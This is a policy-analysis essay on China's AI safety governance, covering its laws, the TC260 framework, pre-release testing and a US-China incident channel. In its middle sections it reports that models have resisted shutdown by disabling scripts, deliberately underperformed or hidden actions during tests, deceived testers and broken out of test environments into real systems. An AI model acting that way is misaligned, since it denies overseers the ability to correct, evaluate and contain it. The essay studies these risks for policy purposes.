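Chinese officials would have reason to test powerful AI systems and plan for accidents whether they feared for the Party's rule or for humanity's survival. Since 2024 they have addressed AI in a law, an emergency plan, a five-year plan and three editions of a safety framework. Most of these documents set priorities for government departments, and few specify what an AI company must do before it releases a model.

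### Laws and plans

In July 2024 the Third Plenum called for an oversight system for AI *anquan* (safety and security). The Central Committee set 2029 as the deadline for all the reforms in that decision, so China isn't behind its own schedule. But in the autumn of 2026 it still had no general AI law. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

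China's national emergency plan covers disasters, accidents, epidemics and threats to public order. The version that the leadership issued in February 2025 briefly mentions AI security among the dangers that officials should prepare for, but no detailed plan for an AI emergency is public. Ministries and provinces base their own plans on the national one, so an official who wants to rehearse an AI accident can now cite it.

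China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision, but it places no specific duty on AI companies. The same amendments raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious breaches of the law, such as those that stop critical infrastructure from working. A company whose AI agent shut down a power grid might face that fine, though it would be small for one that spends billions on computing.

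The 15th Five-Year Plan, approved in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute points out in DigiChina's collection of comments on the new plan. The new plan even calls on China to "explore" artificial general intelligence.

For emerging industries, the plan favours "trigger-based regulation". Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the same collection that officials let companies go ahead, then step in quickly when concrete risks appear. She notes that a permissive approach helped China's early internet companies grow, and that the government now treats generative AI similarly. This works well when officials can repair the damage after the first complaints, as with a faulty delivery app, but badly for an accident that nobody could undo.

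The government has been most specific about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

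### Three versions of a safety framework

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has described loss of control in far more detail than any Chinese law. It published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The Straits Times describes the relevant passages in the first two versions. The third version is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

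| Version | What TC260 feared |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, then compete with people for control |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | The same, but perhaps after a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Models might deceive their testers and refuse instructions, as some reportedly have; AI that improves itself might outrun human prediction and control |

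China wrote the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to the introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). China Media Project's *responding to ai risks* (2024) notes that the first version considered the danger of AI trying to seize control from humans. But this was one danger in a long list. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* groups it with indirect effects of AI, such as job losses and students who stop thinking for themselves, and compares the first version overall to a "declaration" of goals.

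In the second version, TC260 made "preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles. According to an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, see growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They treat the document as a guide to the views of China's technical experts and policy advisers, which its leaders may not share.

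The phrase "preventing loss of control" (防范失控) was therefore in an official standards document four months before Xi raised loss of control with the Politburo in January 2026. He may have picked it up from specialists, much as he seems to have picked up "world-class" from air force theorists. By September 2026, officials below him were repeating his language, which was starting to look like a fixed formula. Version 3.0 repeats Xi's Shanghai sentence on monitoring, early warning and human control almost word for word. A day after its release, the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, also spoke of preventing AI from "getting out of control" and of holding the "bottom line of security", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

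### What version 3.0 adds

In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI helps build better AI, which then improves its successor. The committee says the speed and direction of this process might exceed what people can foresee and control, and it asks for "attention and vigilance". Xi uses the same Chinese word for vigilance, 警惕, in his warnings about black swans. Like Xi, the committee doesn't explain in that passage what a vigilant official should do.

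The section on model safety is more concrete. It says that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain permissions and outside resources without authorization, and get around safeguards. A model may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 lists these behaviors alongside "hallucinations", the false statements chatbots make up, as faults of the models themselves. It still lists escape from human control among AI's possible long-term effects on society.

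A box in the text gives three examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user ordered them to stop, in some cases by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable evaluation. One model, trying to raise its test score, broke out of its isolated environment and into real computer systems. TC260 does not name any company, but the last example closely resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

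In other passages, however, TC260 gives development and security equal weight, then calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It lists foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI because they could cut off supplies of chips and software, and it puts them in the same chapter as models that lie to their testers. On catastrophic risks, it asks only for research into norms that countries could agree on.

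Parts of the framework resemble a working manual. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, describes five grades of risk and an appendix on managing agents throughout their life cycle, which it compares to managing staff from hiring to dismissal. Under the appendix, operators should give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and a person should approve high-risk actions. When operators retire an agent, they should cancel its credentials and stop any processes still running. Stopping those processes is especially useful if the agent has left part of itself running somewhere.

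### Legal force

The framework is guidance, so companies can legally ignore it. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and he thought companies that followed it would win customers' trust. Chinese companies depend on regulators for permission to operate, so guidance may influence them more than it would in a country where companies can easily sue the regulator. But they can still skip tests they find expensive.

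TC260 drafted version 3.0 with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The companies know how the technology works, but they also have an interest in keeping the rules light.

Officials have acknowledged gaps in AI testing and defences. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests of safety guardrails, and tests for poisoned training data and for hidden backdoors in open-source components. His remarks appeared in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report carried by the state radio broadcaster CNR. In January the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, whose expert briefed the Politburo that month, had described defences for AI as still exploratory and testing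 as increasingly difficult.

### Testing before release

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before publicly releasing a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, the company tests the model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subverting state power to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It must also answer nearly all of a set of harmless questions, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

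These tests have pass marks, but they mostly check what a model tells people. They don't require a company to find out whether the model can copy itself, hack into a power station or recognise when it is being tested, so a model could score 100% and still have all three abilities.

The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China. The exemption makes sense for censorship, because a model the public can't use won't expose them to forbidden ideas, but it leaves a large gap in protection against loss of control. In the breakout that TC260 describes, the model was still being tested, so registration at public launch would have come too late.

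Some Chinese organisations test for such dangers voluntarily. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments that cover safety testing. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab published tests of leading models for abilities such as hacking, deception and self-replication, and judged that none had crossed its red lines. So China has people who can do this testing, but companies don't need their approval. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments, but Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, a measure the American company Anthropic has advocated.

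Open models are the hardest to control after release. TC260 acknowledges that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot update every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders can't easily check them. The government has not announced a general limit on publishing open models, despite media reports of possible restrictions. Version 3.0 calls for more openness in international AI cooperation.

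### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the government institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023 to study and test advanced AI. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

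The association hosts international conferences and gives foreign governments and researchers a point of contact, but it is not a regulator. It has no known legal power to inspect a laboratory, demand a model for testing or stop a release, so it can do little about a company that declines to cooperate. Its own budget, if it has one, is not public, though its members could do a lot of testing with their own staff and money.

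In August 2026 the British institute produced the best-known warning about a Chinese model. According to The Straits Times, Kimi K3, an advanced model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, bypassed the closed environment in which the institute was testing it. Chinese testers may have found the same problem earlier without disclosing it, in which case neither foreign users nor other Chinese laboratories could learn from it.

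### Targets and money for development

The government has set much clearer goals for spreading AI than for making it safe. In August 2025 the State Council published its opinions on "AI Plus", a programme to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The programme aims for more than 70% of relevant users to have adopted AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The State Council did not explain how to measure adoption, so local officials can easily report success.

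The same document's paragraph on safety mentions opaque models, hallucinations and discrimination, and repeats the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It sets no numerical targets or deadlines for this work. Officials who want to please their superiors can count the factories that have installed AI agents, but they haven't been told how many models to test or how many accidents to rehearse.

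Funding is just as lopsided, as far as outsiders can see. In January 2025 the state set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and the Bank of China promised the AI industry a trillion yuan in financing over five years. By the end of 2025, banks had lent 3.63 trillion yuan to small and medium-sized technology companies, according to Paul Triolo in DigiChina, and some were aiming to increase such lending by about 30%. These sums overstate the spending on AI because loans have to be repaid and many of the companies do other things. There is no comparable public figure for AI safety. Safety research also costs far less than data centres, so even a generous safety budget would look small by comparison.

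*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report by a team at Fudan University, finds that development has become the main theme of national AI policies around the world, not only in China, while security has lost some of its emphasis. The team cites the American turn to deregulation and the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes. It also calls security a "bottom-line issue" for the international community.

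### The agreement with the United States

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This set a clear limit on a catastrophic risk, but it was easy to accept because neither military wanted to hand the decision to a machine. The agreement included no way to verify compliance.

On 25 September 2026, after Xi's summit with President Trump, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement, which called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese version, which kept the ordinary term. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the next exchange would take place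 by November.

The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom, a Greek technology site, pointed out.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave different examples of incidents the channel might cover. Triolo suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country could be enough to require a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an agent from a Shanghai laboratory breaks into an American university's computers, but engineers stop it within an hour, before it does any damage. Beijing would have to call Washington under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's. Triolo's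 threshold would lead to many more calls, including some about trivial break-ins, but it would also include near misses that both countries could learn from.

Triolo pointed out that for a channel to work, both countries would first need to make AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. China already requires some of this reporting. Since November 2025, companies there have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. The Shanghai laboratory would probably have to report the break-in if it was serious enough, but a laboratory that caught its model lying to testers, with no break-in, probably would not.

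By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be valuable because the tests that China requires before release do not cover dangerous abilities such as hacking, deception and self-replication. But the article reports no shared test or exchange of incident data.

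### Applying the five marks

The first mark is a named scenario, and TC260 has provided several. It describes models that disable a shutdown script, hide their abilities from testers and attack outside computers, though it doesn't name the models. Engineers can design a test for each of these behaviours. The leadership has been less specific, except about foreign AI. On 13 September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that two American models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

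Most of the evidence suggests that China has not met the second mark, accepting a cost. Beijing is not publicly known to have delayed a powerful model because it might escape control. The State Council wants agents almost everywhere by 2030, and TC260 puts innovation first. No Chinese rule makes companies spend a set share of their research budgets on safety, though Andrew Yao and his colleagues asked large companies to spend a third. Yet Beijing is willing to impose some burdensome precautions on AI companies, which have to hire reviewers, filter training data and wait for approval so that their chatbots do not say anything politically unacceptable.

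There is little evidence that bad news reaches the top. Wang Zhiwei's public admission about testing is encouraging, as is a 1 September warning from Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. The duty to report cyber incidents would also help. But it isn't known whether any engineer at a Chinese laboratory has ever reported a dangerous model to the government or, if one has, what happened to them afterwards. The law on infectious diseases now protects doctors who raise a false alarm in good faith, but engineers have no equivalent protection specific to AI.

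China does best at revising its plans in response to evidence. TC260 has updated its framework every year, and its 2026 examples include behaviour that was only a prediction in 2024. It published an account of an incident much like the July break-in about two months after the break-in happened. Governments rarely update a technical document so quickly. So far, the revisions have changed what officials advise, but not what a company must prove before it launches a model.

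The evidence on whether China acts before irreversible harm is mixed. Officials wrote guidelines for agents, started work on a mandatory standard and agreed to an incident channel before any known AI disaster in China. But under trigger-based regulation, officials act after a concrete risk appears. Chinese companies can also still publish a powerful open model without a mandatory test for dangerous abilities, and nobody can recall the model once it is published.

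### Are the measures simply late?

A defender of Beijing could reply that it is too early to judge. Xiaomeng Lu explained after the Shanghai speech that Chinese officials saw the dangers of the most advanced models as remote while Chinese companies lagged behind. DeepSeek's R1 drew the world's attention only in January 2025, and Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, two months before Version 3.0. A government can't write a good safety test in a few weeks, and the United States, whose companies reached the frontier much earlier, had no general federal requirement for such tests either.

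This is a reasonable explanation for the missing tests, especially as China's regulators say they lack the means to carry them out, but a less convincing one for China's priorities. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and China's rules on generative AI took effect the following August, about two weeks before the first big Chinese chatbots opened to the general public. Beijing had a worst case in mind, so it acted before Chinese companies had caught up or a Chinese chatbot had caused unrest, and it made companies bear the cost.

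Political content was easier to regulate because the government already had staff and lists of forbidden subjects from decades of censoring the internet. Testing whether a model is deceiving its testers takes rarer skills, and even the best laboratories do it imperfectly. Still, the Shanghai AI Lab was running such tests in 2025, so regulators could have made a simple version mandatory for the few companies that train the most powerful models.

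The standard for agents will be a better test of the defenders' claim that Beijing needed time than anything published so far, because it is meant to be mandatory. The defenders will have been right if the standard requires companies to check models for deception and resistance to shutdown before release, and lets regulators block models that fail. TC260 has already described most of what such checks would look for.
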